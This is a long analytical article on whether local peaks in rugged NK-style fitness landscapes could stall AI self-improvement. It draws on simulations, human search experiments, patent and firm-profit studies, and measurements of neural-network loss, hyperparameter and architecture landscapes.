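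*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) argues explicitly from local peaks, using the NK model to simulate scientific communities that adopt AI. It explains that when K is large, local improvements can mislead researchers about where the best solution lies. The paper is about science in general, with treatments for a neglected disease as an example, rather than AI that improves itself. Its warning would apply to AI research if the choices there interact as strongly as in the simulation.

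### The reply that a designer can plan

Yudkowsky responds to the second premise, though he writes about hill climbing by natural selection rather than NK landscapes. He argues that evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times because the intermediate forms are hard to find, and that it almost never "locally hill-climbs into that design". Engineers can reach a wheel, he says, because they can imagine the whole design and correct it before they build anything. He repeated the point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2017, using the example of steel bones, which no animal has evolved although engineers build skyscrapers with steel frames.

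Yudkowsky infers that designing intelligence should be no harder for engineers than it was for natural selection. He expects early AI systems to fall between natural selection and human engineers in their ability to reach such designs, and advanced systems to surpass both. If he is right, local peaks would be a greater danger to early self-improving systems than to later ones.

He also explains how small steps can produce strongly interdependent parts. Suppose gene B is useful only with gene A. Once A is common, B can spread, and then a new version of A that depends on B can spread too. The result fails if either part is missing, although every step was an improvement. Interdependence among the parts of an AI system is therefore weak evidence that small changes could not have built it.

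*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* accepts that each evolutionary step must increase fitness, and that artificial minds could therefore have designs that evolution cannot reach. But it argues that intelligence may not have a large enough advantage over evolution. Its example is altruism, which evolution produced even though altruism works at a level above the individual. The disagreement is then about how much further ahead a designer can look than evolution can.

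The NK model suggests that whether a designer can plan a way off a local optimum depends on K. A landscape with 100 choices and K = 2 has about 10^30 configurations, but only 800 random numbers determine all their scores. A designer who worked out those numbers from experience could predict the score of an untried configuration and plan a route across a valley. With K = 99, even the cleverest designer could only guess, because the scores of tested configurations give no information about untried ones.

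Yudkowsky concedes the same point in his reply to Chollet. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, the next toss is still 50–50 after a thousand heads in a row, and no method of prediction can do better than chance. But he argues that general methods work in the real world because it has regularities to learn. His argument that self-improvement won't stall therefore holds only if AI design has learnable regularities too.

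He accepts that some loops may not take off. In his "intelligence fizzle" scenario, an amount of work w brings an improvement of only log(w), because search spaces are exponentially large and the easy discoveries run out. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work bring a gain of 6.908. Reinvesting that gain raises the total to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Long jumps on an NK landscape have similarly logarithmic returns.

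Yudkowsky thinks human evolution is evidence against such steeply diminishing returns, because natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. But he allows that an AI might be unable to improve itself until it can do real computer science, just as mice would do no better than chance at modifying mice. He also suggests that if many simple self-improving systems all got stuck at about the same level, one hard step could be blocking them and progress beyond it could be easy, although he has little confidence in this argument.

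Other optimists do not discuss ruggedness. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the feedback from AI improving AI software may outweigh diminishing returns, and could produce dramatically better systems within months even with fixed computing power. In Schlak's article, the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber names the speed of light and available computing power as the only limits. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist and co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, says in the same article that solutions exist for all the obstacles and need only refinement. He puts the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within five.

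### A searcher whose reach grows

*An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, simulates an AI that gets better at searching as its intelligence rises. Each point on a grid represents an algorithm, and the point's height represents the algorithm's intelligence. A program for drawing artificial mountains generates the heights, so nearby points have similar heights.

The AI starts at a random point and repeats three steps:

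1. Its resources grow by 0.1 per cent. Its intelligence is the height of its current point (or 1, if that is greater) multiplied by its resources.
2. It moves to the highest adjacent point if that is an improvement.
3. It examines every point in a cube around its position and moves to the highest one.

In a landscape with n dimensions, the cube extends a distance of intelligence^(2/n) in each direction. The number of points in it therefore grows roughly with the square of intelligence, so an AI that doubles its intelligence can search about four times as many points. If the larger cube contains a higher peak, the AI moves there at once, even across a deep valley.

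niplav ran the model once on each of 14 landscapes, which had one to eight dimensions and up to 43 million points. After the first time step, nine runs showed sudden jumps in intelligence. Four had one jump, four had two and one had three, though niplav considered one of these runs probably invalid. In one run, a single jump made the AI about 16 times more intelligent. The five runs without jumps were on the five smallest landscapes. There the AI can see nearly everything almost at once. On a one-dimensional landscape of 8,193 points, for example, an intelligence of 100 gives a search radius of 10,000.

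In this model, the AI can eventually get past a local peak because the cube it searches keeps growing. Over the 2,048 time steps of a run, its resources grow nearly eightfold even if it discovers nothing, which increases the number of points it can search about 60-fold. On a small enough grid, the cube eventually reaches a higher peak if there is one.

This would help much less on a large NK landscape. Suppose an AI with an intelligence of 250 can test 250², or 62,500, configurations of 100 yes-or-no choices. That covers every change of up to two choices. An eightfold increase in intelligence raises the number to four million, slightly too few to cover every change of up to four choices. The result therefore depends on how quickly the search grows compared with the distance between peaks.

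niplav lists several other weaknesses. The space of possible algorithms is nothing like a small grid, and most algorithms should have no intelligence at all, whereas the mountain program makes most points fairly good. A capable AI would also search more systematically. In a later comment, niplav wrote of no longer endorsing the post very much. The model is useful mainly as an example of how the second premise can fail when a higher score widens the search.

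### An NK simulation of intelligent search

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) uses NK landscapes to study how much intelligence speeds up discovery. Each of 100 choices stands for a hypothesis about the world. An agent tests a hypothesis by changing that choice, and keeps the change if its score rises. It can test some hypotheses only after confirming others, much as players of a strategy game must unlock technologies in order. Most scenarios also include useless hypotheses that waste the agent's time.

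The agent's intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β, the agent picks the available hypothesis that would raise its score most, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the available hypotheses would help, its chance of picking a helpful one is β + (1 − β)r. For a given set of hypotheses, a more intelligent agent therefore finds the next improvement faster by a factor of

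[β_high + (1 − β_high)r] / [β_low + (1 − β_low)r]

The factor between β = 0.9 and β = 0.1 is 1.7 when half the hypotheses help and 8.3 when one in a hundred does. It cannot exceed 9, the ratio of the two β values.

The table gives the average time that agents needed to finish, over 100 runs for each scenario.

| Scenario | K | Useless hypotheses per real one | Time per test | Time at β = 0.1 | Time at β = 0.9 | Speed-up |
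|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available | 2 | 0 | 1 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| The same, with distractions | 2 | 3 | 1 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital research | 4 | 9 | 1 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Physical research | 6 | 9 | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |

Luuk concludes that intelligence helps most when there are many bad ideas to avoid, but that slow experiments still limit progress. Even an agent with β = 1 needed 902 time units in the physical scenario. When Luuk added compulsory approval delays to the digital scenario, the speed-up fell from 8.6 to 2.8. He uses this result as part of his case for regulating what AI systems can do and know.

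The simulation provides little evidence about local peaks. All the agents reached about the same final fitness, usually after 9 to 12 successful changes, so the results measure how long a search takes, not what fitness it reaches. K and the time per test also both rise between the digital and physical scenarios, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of ruggedness.

Some agents may even stop before they reach a peak, because they test each hypothesis only once. Suppose an agent starts at 001 on the three-choice landscape from Kauffman and Johnsen and tests a change to each choice in order. It rejects the first change, which would lower its score from 0.50 to 0.40, accepts the second and rejects the third. It finishes at 011 with a score of 0.53. Changing the first choice would now raise its score to 0.70, but the agent has already rejected that change and won't test it again.

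Luuk argues that an agent able to cross valleys would only confirm hypotheses in a different order and gain at most a constant factor in speed. That would be true if every agent had to make the same set of changes. On an NK landscape, however, crossing a valley can lead to a higher peak, so it could improve the final result as well as the speed.

The agents also never become more intelligent. Luuk regards unlocking new hypotheses as recursive self-improvement in miniature, but each agent's β and the time per test stay constant. The maximum speed-up of 9 follows from the two values of β he compares. Choosing 0.009 for the weaker agent raises the maximum to 100. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation leaves out better instruments, which could make later experiments much faster.

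### How capable a system is at the peak

Even if the first three premises are true, the NK model cannot establish the fourth. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and it doesn't specify how much capability a given score represents. On the three-choice landscape, a climber that starts at 011 moves from 0.53 to 0.70 and stops. If each additional 0.01 made an AI 1 per cent more capable, that climb would make it about 18 per cent more capable. If each 0.01 doubled its capability, the same climb would multiply its capability by about 131,000. The peaks are in the same places either way, because their locations depend only on which of two neighbours scores higher.

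The complexity catastrophe, in which local peaks get lower as N and K grow, does not settle the argument over local optima in AI self-improvement. It depends partly on calculating fitness as the average of the components' contributions, and nobody has shown that an AI's capability is an average of this kind.

There is some evidence that incremental search can get very far. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or understanding, so any local peaks didn't stop small steps from getting at least that far. But he also cites an estimate that evolution tried 10^30 to 10^40 organisms to get there, so this isn't evidence that incremental search is fast. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky notes that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, far surpassed the best humans in three days. But Go has fixed rules and an unambiguous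 winner, so each test takes far fewer resources and gives a clearer result than most tests in AI research.

Progress could also end because even the best possible system is not much better than the current one. Thorstad says that if algorithms and architectures are already close to the best achievable performance, little room remains to speed them up. Better search would not help in that case, whereas it could help a system stuck on a low local peak.

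*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI capability x as approaching a frontier X that can move. The difficulty of further progress rises at a rate of β/(X − x), where β determines how sharply progress gets harder (this β is unrelated to Luuk's measure of intelligence). Progress reinforces itself while the gain from better AI, g, exceeds this rate. With X = 10, β = 2 and g = 1, growth reinforces itself until x reaches 8 and then loses momentum, so the same system might go through an explosion and then a stall. A new architecture could raise X and start another period of rapid growth.

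Whether a local peak would prevent an intelligence explosion depends on how high the peak is and how "explosion" is defined. Thorstad argues against the claim that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he notes that even doubling every two years would take 20 years to produce a thousandfold increase. A system that stopped at ten times human ability would fall far short of that claim but could still transform research and the economy. A few rounds of successful self-improvement would not show which outcome to expect. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that gains over a limited number of generations do not necessarily lead to sustained acceleration.

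## Tests of the model with inventors, firms and laboratory subjects

The simulations assume that a searcher makes small changes and keeps only those that help, and they predict that interdependence will leave such a searcher worse off. Researchers have tested the assumption in laboratory experiments with people, and the prediction against patent records and the market value of companies. The laboratory results are easier to interpret because the experimenter builds the landscape and knows where its peaks are. Outside the laboratory, researchers have to estimate K indirectly.

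### How people search an NK landscape

Stephan Billinger, Nils Stieglitz and Terry Schumacher brought the NK model into the laboratory in *Search on Rugged Landscapes* (2014). Their participants searched close to the current configuration after a success and gradually farther away after failures. Ruggedness affected their search only indirectly, by changing how often they succeeded or failed. They also explored too much, giving up on local search while there were still improvements to find, whereas a hill climber explores too little.

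Benincasa (2020), in *Evolutionary Behavioral Economics*, used the same kind of task to study the effect of deadlines. 72 students at the University of Trento designed pictures from ten symbols, each of which could be on or off. They sold the pictures to an imaginary space traveller, whose payments followed an NK landscape. Each student searched one smooth landscape (K = 0) and one rugged landscape (K = 5, with 32 peaks). Half had ten tries on each landscape and half had 20. Students could see all their earlier pictures and payments, but they did not know K or the highest possible payment. They also did not know that every search started from the worst of the 1,024 configurations.

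| Result | Smooth landscape | Rugged landscape |
|---|---|---|
| Best score so far, averaged over ten tries | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Best score so far, averaged over 20 tries | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Students who found the global peak | 41 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Average number of symbols changed per try | 2.63 | 2.53 |

Students scored lower on the rugged landscape, as the model predicts, but they may have run out of tries rather than got stuck on local peaks. None of the 72 found the global peak, and if they had all guessed at random, only about one would have found it in so few tries. All the students searched the same rugged landscape, so some of the difference in scores may come from its particular shape.

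The results from the smooth landscape show more about how people search. On it, a hill climber that started from the worst configuration and switched each symbol once would reach the global peak in exactly ten tries. But 31 of the 72 students never reached the peak, although half of the group had 20 tries. People did worse than a mechanical hill climber on the easiest possible landscape, which fits the earlier finding that they explore too much.

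The table gives the number of symbols that differed from the student's best picture so far. The standard deviation was about 2.1, so some tries must have changed six symbols or more. On a landscape with ten choices and K = 5, the correlation between the scores of two configurations is 0.4 if they differ in one choice, 0.13 if they differ in two and 0.03 if they differ in three, so changing three symbols was close to a long jump. On the smooth landscape, the same change leaves a correlation of 0.7. The students changed about the same number of symbols on both landscapes, so they seem not to have adjusted to the difference.

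Students with only ten tries explored more widely than those with 20. Over the first ten tries, they scored slightly higher on average on the smooth landscape (0.83 against 0.81) and lower on the rugged one (0.73 against 0.76), although only the first difference was statistically significant. As the deadline approached, students who were doing badly became more cautious and those who were doing well became more adventurous. The rule that failure widens search may therefore hold only while there is enough time to recover.

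A person also has to decide when to stop searching, whereas a hill-climbing algorithm simply stops once it has tested every neighbour without finding an improvement. With ten choices, confirming that a configuration is a local peak takes ten failed tests, which is half of the longer budget in Benincasa's experiment. In *Exploration and exploitation in complex search tasks*, Billinger, Srikanth and colleagues (2021) studied how feedback influences the decision to continue searching and, separately, the decision about how far away to search.

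Other people can influence both decisions. *Managing exploration in organizations* (Richter, Janjic and colleagues, 2023) reports four laboratory studies with a total of 444 participants. Those who received regular appraisals from a superior searched for longer and tried more distant configurations, even though the feedback only repeated what they already knew. Asking participants to justify their choices had no effect by itself, and neither did appraisals from peers or subordinates. Richter and colleagues think that people search harder to look industrious when their boss cannot judge the quality of their search. In the standard NK model, by contrast, the searcher's rule does not depend on who is observing the search.

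Richter and colleagues describe too little exploration as a known problem in many settings, but the participants in the 2014 experiment explored too much. How much people lose when they fail may explain the difference. Benincasa's students lost only one try if they made a bad picture, and only the top three in each session of 18 won a prize, so they had little to lose by taking risks. Benincasa cites research in which such prizes did not change people's attitude to risk, but a manager whose factory reorganization fails still loses far more than one turn in a game.

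People can also search by building a mental model of the problem, which neither a hill climber nor a random jumper does. In *Searching far away from the lamp-post* (Vuculescu, 2017), participants searched a rugged landscape with a hierarchical structure that they could discover, and they began to base their moves on such a model as they gathered information. The random contributions of a standard NK landscape offer few patterns to discover, so experiments that use it probably understate how well people search when a problem has some order. *Human Search in a Fitness Landscape* (Vuculescu, Pedersen and colleagues, 2020) adds that the usual way of measuring ruggedness is limited, because the difficulty of a landscape depends on how people search it.

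### Groups that share what they find

When many people search together, good solutions can spread, but everyone may end up climbing the same hill. In a simulation by David Lazer and Allan Friedman, groups whose members could see only a few others' solutions did better in the long run than groups whose members could see everyone's. Slower communication kept solutions in the less connected groups varied for longer.

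Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found the opposite in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), which reports 256 web experiments where groups of 16 people worked on the same problem. Groups did better than people working alone, and efficient networks did better than inefficient ones, even though the problem had features that should have favoured slow communication. Mason and Watts explain the result by how individuals chose between exploring and copying, which depended on the network, strategic considerations and how much higher the best peak was than the others.

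*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports 16 competitions in which data scientists tried to improve statistical models and adopted only better solutions. As the simulation predicts, groups with inefficient networks consistently found better solutions than groups with efficient networks.

Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Mason and Watts used a simple surface with very few dimensions, which 16 people can cover fairly well even if they soon share their findings. A statistical model involves many more choices, so a group that converges early leaves much more of the landscape unexplored.

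Two simulations suggest that how people learn from one another also matters. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016) compares ten networks and finds that either efficient or inefficient ones can perform better, depending on the rule members use to learn from others. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) distinguishes copying a better performer from working with someone to find a solution that neither would have found alone. In its model, inefficient networks do better when members mostly copy, and efficient networks do better when they mostly collaborate. Groups that only copy often do worse than people working independently, which did not happen in Mason and Watts's experiments. Groups can gain from both methods if well-connected members collaborate first and copy later.

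### Inferring interdependence from patents

Testing the model on real inventions requires an estimate of how strongly an invention's parts depend on one another. Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson developed one from the subclasses that the US patent office assigns to each patent, treating each subclass as a component. The value of a component that inventors have combined with many others probably does not depend much on any one of them, whereas a component that keeps appearing with the same few others may not work well without them.

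Lee and Alnahedh (2016), in *Industries’ Potential for Interdependency and Profitability*, describe the calculation. The ease of recombining a component is

E = number of other subclasses combined with it / number of patents that use it

A component that appears in 100 patents with 50 different partners has an E of 0.5. With only five partners, its E would be 0.05. The interdependence score is the inverse of E, so it is 2 in the first case and 20 in the second. A patent's score is an average over its components.

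Fleming and Sorenson reported in 2001 that later patents cited inventions with highly interdependent components less often, and they compared this to Kauffman's complexity catastrophe. In *Science as a map in technological search* (2004), they argue that science leads inventors more directly to useful combinations, warns them away from fruitless ones and encourages them to continue after failures. Science helps most when the components are tightly coupled. This agrees with the model, since local search can reach the top of a smooth landscape without such guidance.

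In another of Fleming's patent studies, refining a familiar combination (a form of local search) made an invention more useful, but usefulness declined as inventors continued to use the same combination, according to AcaWiki's summary, *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*. A hill climber would produce this pattern even at K = 0, so the decline is not evidence of local peaks.

Citations and patents are also imperfect records of search. A citation shows that an invention was relevant to later inventors, but the invention may not have worked well or made money. Most failed attempts never become patents, so the data omit many of the low points on the landscape.

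### Does the patent measure capture K?

Unlike K, which stays the same whatever the searcher does, the patent measure depends on what inventors did. If the component with 50 partners appears in another 100 patents with no new partners, its E falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and its interdependence score doubles from 2 to 4. Yet the technology may not have changed, because inventors may simply have stuck to familiar combinations. If so, using the score to explain their success is partly circular.

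Lee and Alnahedh interpret such a rise differently. They argue that refining a combination deepens the links between its parts, while bringing in new components loosens them. Their industry scores are averages over patents, and the mean score across 135 industries was 44 in 1988 but 54 over the period from 1988 to 1996. That rise could reflect deeper links or the accumulation of patents. To address the second possibility, they repeated their analysis with the scores fixed at their 1988 level.

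Two checks against people's opinions only weakly support the measure. Inventors said how much changing one part of their invention would require changes to the others, and their answers correlated at 0.30 with the patent scores. At the industry level, the scores correlated at 0.26 with a survey in which research managers described how far complexity protected their innovations. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores share only about 9 and 7 per cent of their variation with the two sets of opinions.

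The scores of individual industries also look odd.

| Industry | Managers' score (0 to 1) | Patent score |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic components | 0.67 | 54 |
| Cookies and crackers | 0.60 | 59 |
| Semiconductors | 0.52 | 54 |
| Aircraft | 0.44 | 44 |
| Cosmetics | 0.39 | 74 |
| Motor vehicles | 0.33 | 48 |
| Petroleum refining | 0.31 | 77 |

By the patent measure, aircraft are less interdependent than biscuits, and semiconductors are exactly average. Ice cream scores 77 and cigarettes 89. Aircraft designers have to make thousands of parts work together, but if they can take many of those parts from other industries, the parts will score as easy to recombine. The score may therefore be a better measure of how isolated a technology is from others than of how many of its choices interact.

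### Interdependence and profits

The best-known prediction about firms is that profits rise and then fall as interdependence increases. When interdependence is low, most firms find the best way to operate, and competition between near-identical rivals removes the profit. When it is very high, hardly any firm finds a good way to operate. At intermediate levels, a few firms succeed and the others cannot easily match them.

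In *Does interdependency affect firm and industry profitability?*, Lenox, Rockart and Lewin (2010) tested this with 3,452 firms in 109 US manufacturing industries from 1988 to 1996. They measured interdependence with the 1994 managers' survey and profitability with Tobin's q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the value of its assets. This ratio also reflects the profits that investors expect in future.

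The value of individual firms followed the predicted curve. According to the coefficients that Lee and Alnahedh reprint, firm value peaked at a complexity score of about 0.54, where q was about 64 per cent higher than at a score of 0. At the maximum score of 1, q was about 30 per cent below its peak. But only four of the 62 industries with published scores are above 0.54, so the evidence for the decline comes from a small part of the sample. The average profitability of whole industries rose with interdependence, and Lenox and colleagues could not show that it eventually fell.

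The survey question may have helped to produce the rise. Managers reported the percentage of their innovations for which complexity had protected the competitive advantage. Firms with a protected advantage should be more profitable, whatever K is. An industry would get a low score if complexity hindered every firm's own search but did not keep imitators out.

Lee and Alnahedh repeated the test with the patent measure, which let them add 26 industries and include 3,841 firms in total. This time, both firms and whole industries followed the curve. Average q for an industry rose from 0.84 at the lowest level of interdependence to 1.06 at a moderate level, then fell to 0.10 at the highest. For individual firms, it rose from 0.72 to 0.96, then fell to 0.57. These firm-level changes were small compared with the overall variation. The rise was 12 per cent of a standard deviation and the fall was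 19 per cent.

The steep fall for industries depends on very few cases. When Lee and Alnahedh used the 1988 scores and only the original 109 industries, the curve was not significant by the usual standard. The industries they added included watches and clocks, which had the highest 1988 score, at 97. Cigarettes came next at 79. The estimate of 0.10 therefore describes the far end of the fitted curve, where there is only one industry.

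A stronger part of their study compares each industry with itself over time, which rules out explanations based on permanent differences between industries. The curve remained. Industry profitability was highest at a score of 78 and firm profitability at 66, both above the average industry's score of 54. For a typical manufacturer, more interdependence therefore went with higher profits. This fits better with Rivkin's argument that complexity protects leaders from imitation than with the idea that complexity mainly traps firms. The two effects can coexist, because a firm on a mediocre peak can still earn good profits if its rivals are on lower ones.

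These results cover American manufacturers up to 1996. Service and software firms may differ, since they can often test a change more cheaply than a factory can.

### What it would take to observe a local peak

None of these field studies observed a firm on a local peak. Lee and Alnahedh call an industry's potential for interdependence a theoretical construct that "cannot be directly observed", so they infer it from patents. The existence of peaks is a second inference, based on how citations or profits vary with this inferred interdependence.

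To observe directly that a firm is stuck on a local peak, researchers would have to list the firm's choices and test each single change while everything else stayed the same. Vanguard's map has 48 activities, so they would need at least 48 tests. At three months each, run one after another, the tests would take 12 years, and the market would have changed long before the end. A chain with hundreds of similar branches could run the tests in parallel. Even if every change made things worse, the firm might be on the global peak, so researchers would also have to find a better configuration that differed in several choices.

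Without such tests, researchers cannot tell whether a firm that has stopped improving is on a local peak, in a competency trap, short of money or already close to the best it can do. Profits are not enough to settle this, because they depend on rivals as well as on the firm's own configuration.

Support for the model's predictions is mixed. Interdependence made search less successful in Benincasa's experiment and, as far as the patent measure can be trusted, among inventors. The predicted curve for profits has moderate support for firms and weaker support for whole industries. The model assumes that searchers change one choice at a time, but laboratory subjects made larger changes and often left a slope before reaching its top. Experiments on networks gave conflicting results about whether groups should share information quickly. None of these studies tested Levinthal's prediction that a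 firm's form at founding determines where it ends up. Testing it would require following firms from their founding and recording their practices as well as their profits.

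## How rugged the design spaces of AI systems are

Testing every small change to a firm would take years, but a computer can run such tests on an AI system automatically. For some small design spaces, researchers have trained every possible configuration and counted the local peaks. These counts are evidence about the first premise of the argument for a stall, that strong interactions among design choices create many local peaks. How rugged a design space is depends on whether it consists of a network's weights, its training settings, its architecture or the programs that language models write.

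Most of these studies measure a system's error, or loss, instead of its fitness. Lower loss is better, so a local minimum of the loss is a local peak in performance.

### Weights

For the weights, a step is one training update. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. It makes no progress where the loss surface is level. A level point is a local minimum if the loss rises in every direction, and a saddle point if it rises in some directions and falls in others, as on a mountain pass.

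Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) that saddle points were a more serious obstacle for large networks than the poor local minima researchers used to fear. If each direction were independently and equally likely to curve up or down, a level point would be a minimum one time in 1,024 with ten weights, and one time in about 10^30 with a hundred. The directions are not independent, though, and the odds depend on the loss. Physicists had found that on random smooth surfaces with many dimensions, level points with a high loss almost always have a way down. Nearly all the minima on these surfaces have a loss close to the lowest one, whereas a typical peak on a large, fully random NK landscape is far below the global peak.

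Dauphin and colleagues tested the prediction on a network they trained on reduced versions of two standard image collections. They found level points on the loss surface and measured the share of directions that led down from each. As predicted, this share was larger where the loss was higher. But the network was tiny by present standards, and the theory concerns random surfaces, which the loss surfaces of real networks may not resemble.

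A saddle point can still look like a local minimum for a long time. Suppose the loss is 5x² − y², and training starts at x = 1 and y = 0.001. If each update moves the weights by 0.01 times the slope, x shrinks by 10 per cent per update and y grows by 2 per cent. The loss falls from 5 to almost zero in the first 50 updates, by only about 0.02 over the next 200, and by about 1 over the next 100. A developer who stopped training after 200 updates would wrongly conclude that the loss had reached a minimum.

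Good solutions are also less isolated than they look. Training the same network twice from different random starts gives two different sets of weights, and the straight line between them passes through weights that perform badly. But *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018) reports that a path with a single bend can join the two with low loss all the way. This worked for many kinds of network on standard tests such as CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. Another group independently found almost flat paths at about the same time, according to *Model Merging* (2026). Researchers call this mode connectivity. The paths resemble the level ridges that Gavrilets expected to find between fitness peaks.

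Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, attribute the low-loss paths between solutions to the robustness of well-trained networks, which keep working without some of their neurons or with noise in their signals. Many of these networks' weights can therefore change with little increase in loss. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls "local optima" a misnomer for such solutions.

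Other researchers are more cautious. *Model Merging* notes that the evidence against isolated bad valleys covers particular cases and is not a general theorem about deep networks. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) says that one earlier method does not reliably connect independently trained networks, and that researchers have validated another only for networks with similar weights. Its new method gives more consistent results. A low-loss path connects solutions that are about equally good, so it doesn't show whether a much better solution exists elsewhere.

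Even if poor local minima are rare among weights, they may be common among discrete design choices. Gradient descent follows a slope, and the low-loss paths run through intermediate weights, but there is no slope or intermediate point between giving an agent a tool and not giving it one. The saddle-point argument also relies on a huge number of directions, and a developer may have only a few dozen choices to make.

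### Training settings

Hyperparameters are the training settings that developers choose before training begins, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and the number of examples in each update. Taking a step means changing one setting to the next value on a grid and training the system again.

Pushak and Hoos (2022), in *AutoML Loss Landscapes*, studied eight such landscapes, four of them for a neural network with nine settings. They started from the best configuration and looked for routes along which the loss never fell. A searcher could follow such a route back to the best configuration without the loss rising. They did not count bumps smaller than the measurement error as barriers.

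Of the seven landscapes with usable error estimates, five were consistent with a single minimum. The other two were both for the neural network, and only 3 and 41 of their 62,208 configurations, respectively, had no route to the best one. The 41 formed 18 small, shallow dips.

The landscapes were this smooth even though the settings interacted. In the neural network, interactions among all nine settings had a statistically significant effect over 20 to 24 per cent of each landscape. Yet when Pushak and Hoos optimized each setting once, in any order, they reached a result statistically tied with the best.

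Interactions can be strong without creating local peaks if they change the size of an effect but not its direction. Suppose two settings give scores of 0.1 for 00, 0.2 for 01, 0.3 for 10 and 0.9 for 11. Changing the first setting to 1 adds 0.2 if the second is 0, and 0.7 if the second is 1. The settings interact strongly, but changing either one to 1 always helps, so 11 is the only peak. In the NK model, changing one setting randomly redraws the contributions of the settings that depend on it. This often reverses the direction of an effect, which is why the number of peaks rises with K. Evidence that design choices interact is therefore not enough to establish the first premise of the argument for a stall.

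Pushak and Hoos doubt that their result extends to choices between different kinds of model. One way of preparing the data may be best for one model and poor for another, so a developer might have to change both at once. *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models* (2023) also found that many landscapes had a single optimum, but some, especially for decision trees, had anywhere from a handful to dozens. It found large flat areas too, where changing a setting made little difference.

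The design space looks very different at the edge of the region where training works. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, trained a network with only 272 weights while varying pairs of settings, such as the learning rates of its two layers. Each image covered a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 combinations, or nearly 17 million training runs. The boundary between settings that trained successfully and settings that failed was fractal, meaning it kept showing new detail under magnification, over a more than ten-billion-fold range of scales.

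A smooth boundary on such an image would have a dimension of 1, and one that filled the plane would have a dimension of 2. Sohl-Dickstein measured dimensions from 1.17 to 1.98, according to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which extends the work to the type of network behind today's language models. Near such a boundary, a tiny change in a setting can turn a successful run into a failure. Searchers are likely to face this problem because the best settings are typically near the edge of instability.

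However, a fractal boundary is not evidence of complicated interactions among design choices. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) shows that adding a cosine ripple to a simple loss function can produce one, even when the function has only one variable.

Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, examined the region around the best settings. They trained 1,024 randomly chosen configurations of each of three systems: a small language model, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and an image classifier. If the loss forms a smooth bowl around its minimum, it rises with the square of the distance from the best settings. With d settings that matter, the share of configurations within a small amount δ of the lowest loss is then proportional to

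δ^(d/2)

With four such settings, for example, halving δ leaves a quarter as many configurations. After allowing for random variation between runs, the results fitted this pattern closely for the best 34 to 57 per cent of configurations. Several equally deep bowls would produce the same distribution, so the fit does not prove that there is only one bowl.

The fractal and the bowl are compatible because the two studies examined different regions at different step sizes. A developer who tries learning rates of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004 will see a broad bowl with a cliff somewhere along its side, but not detail at a billionth of that scale. Lourie and colleagues' language model had 33 million weights, thousands of times fewer than today's largest models, so the evidence for a bowl comes from small systems.

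Random variation between training runs can also make a smooth landscape with a single peak look rugged. Lourie and colleagues retrained several configurations of the image classifier 128 times each. Except in the worst configurations, the error rate had a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points. If one configuration is truly 0.1 percentage points better than another, comparing a single run of each will rank them wrongly more than a quarter of the time. A hill climber that relies on single runs can therefore stop at a point that is not a local peak.

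### Architectures

An architecture search changes a network's operations and the connections between them, usually one at a time. Each new network then has to be trained from scratch. Because this training takes a lot of computation, researchers have built benchmarks that store the results for every network in a limited search space.

*Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search* (White, Nolen and Savani, 2020) tests hill climbing on these benchmarks. In the smallest, NASBench-201, a network repeats one building block with six connections. Each connection uses one of five operations, which gives 5^6, or 15,625, architectures. Each architecture has 24 neighbours, because any one of its six connections can switch to any of four other operations.

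The benchmark's creators had trained each network three times. White and colleagues compared landscapes based on one result per network, the average of all three results, and random numbers. From every architecture, they ran a hill climb that always moved to the best neighbour. The table shows the results for a standard image-recognition task.

| Landscape | Average steps before stopping | Local optima | Climbs that reached the global optimum |
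|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three results | 5.4 | 21 | 47% |
| Single results | 5.0 | 55 | 7% |
| Random numbers | 2.6 | 616 | 0.7% |

The random landscape has close to the 625 local optima that Kauffman and Levin's reasoning predicts for 15,625 architectures with 24 neighbours each. The averaged landscape has about one-thirtieth as many. Similar architectures therefore tend to perform similarly, and the real landscape is far from fully random.

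Most of the apparent local optima in the single-run results came from chance differences between training runs. Averaging three runs removes only about 42 per cent of this variation, so some of the remaining 21 may be false too. Measured protein landscapes have the same problem. Repeating a test may be a better use of a developer's computing power than looking for cleverer ways to escape a local optimum that might not exist.

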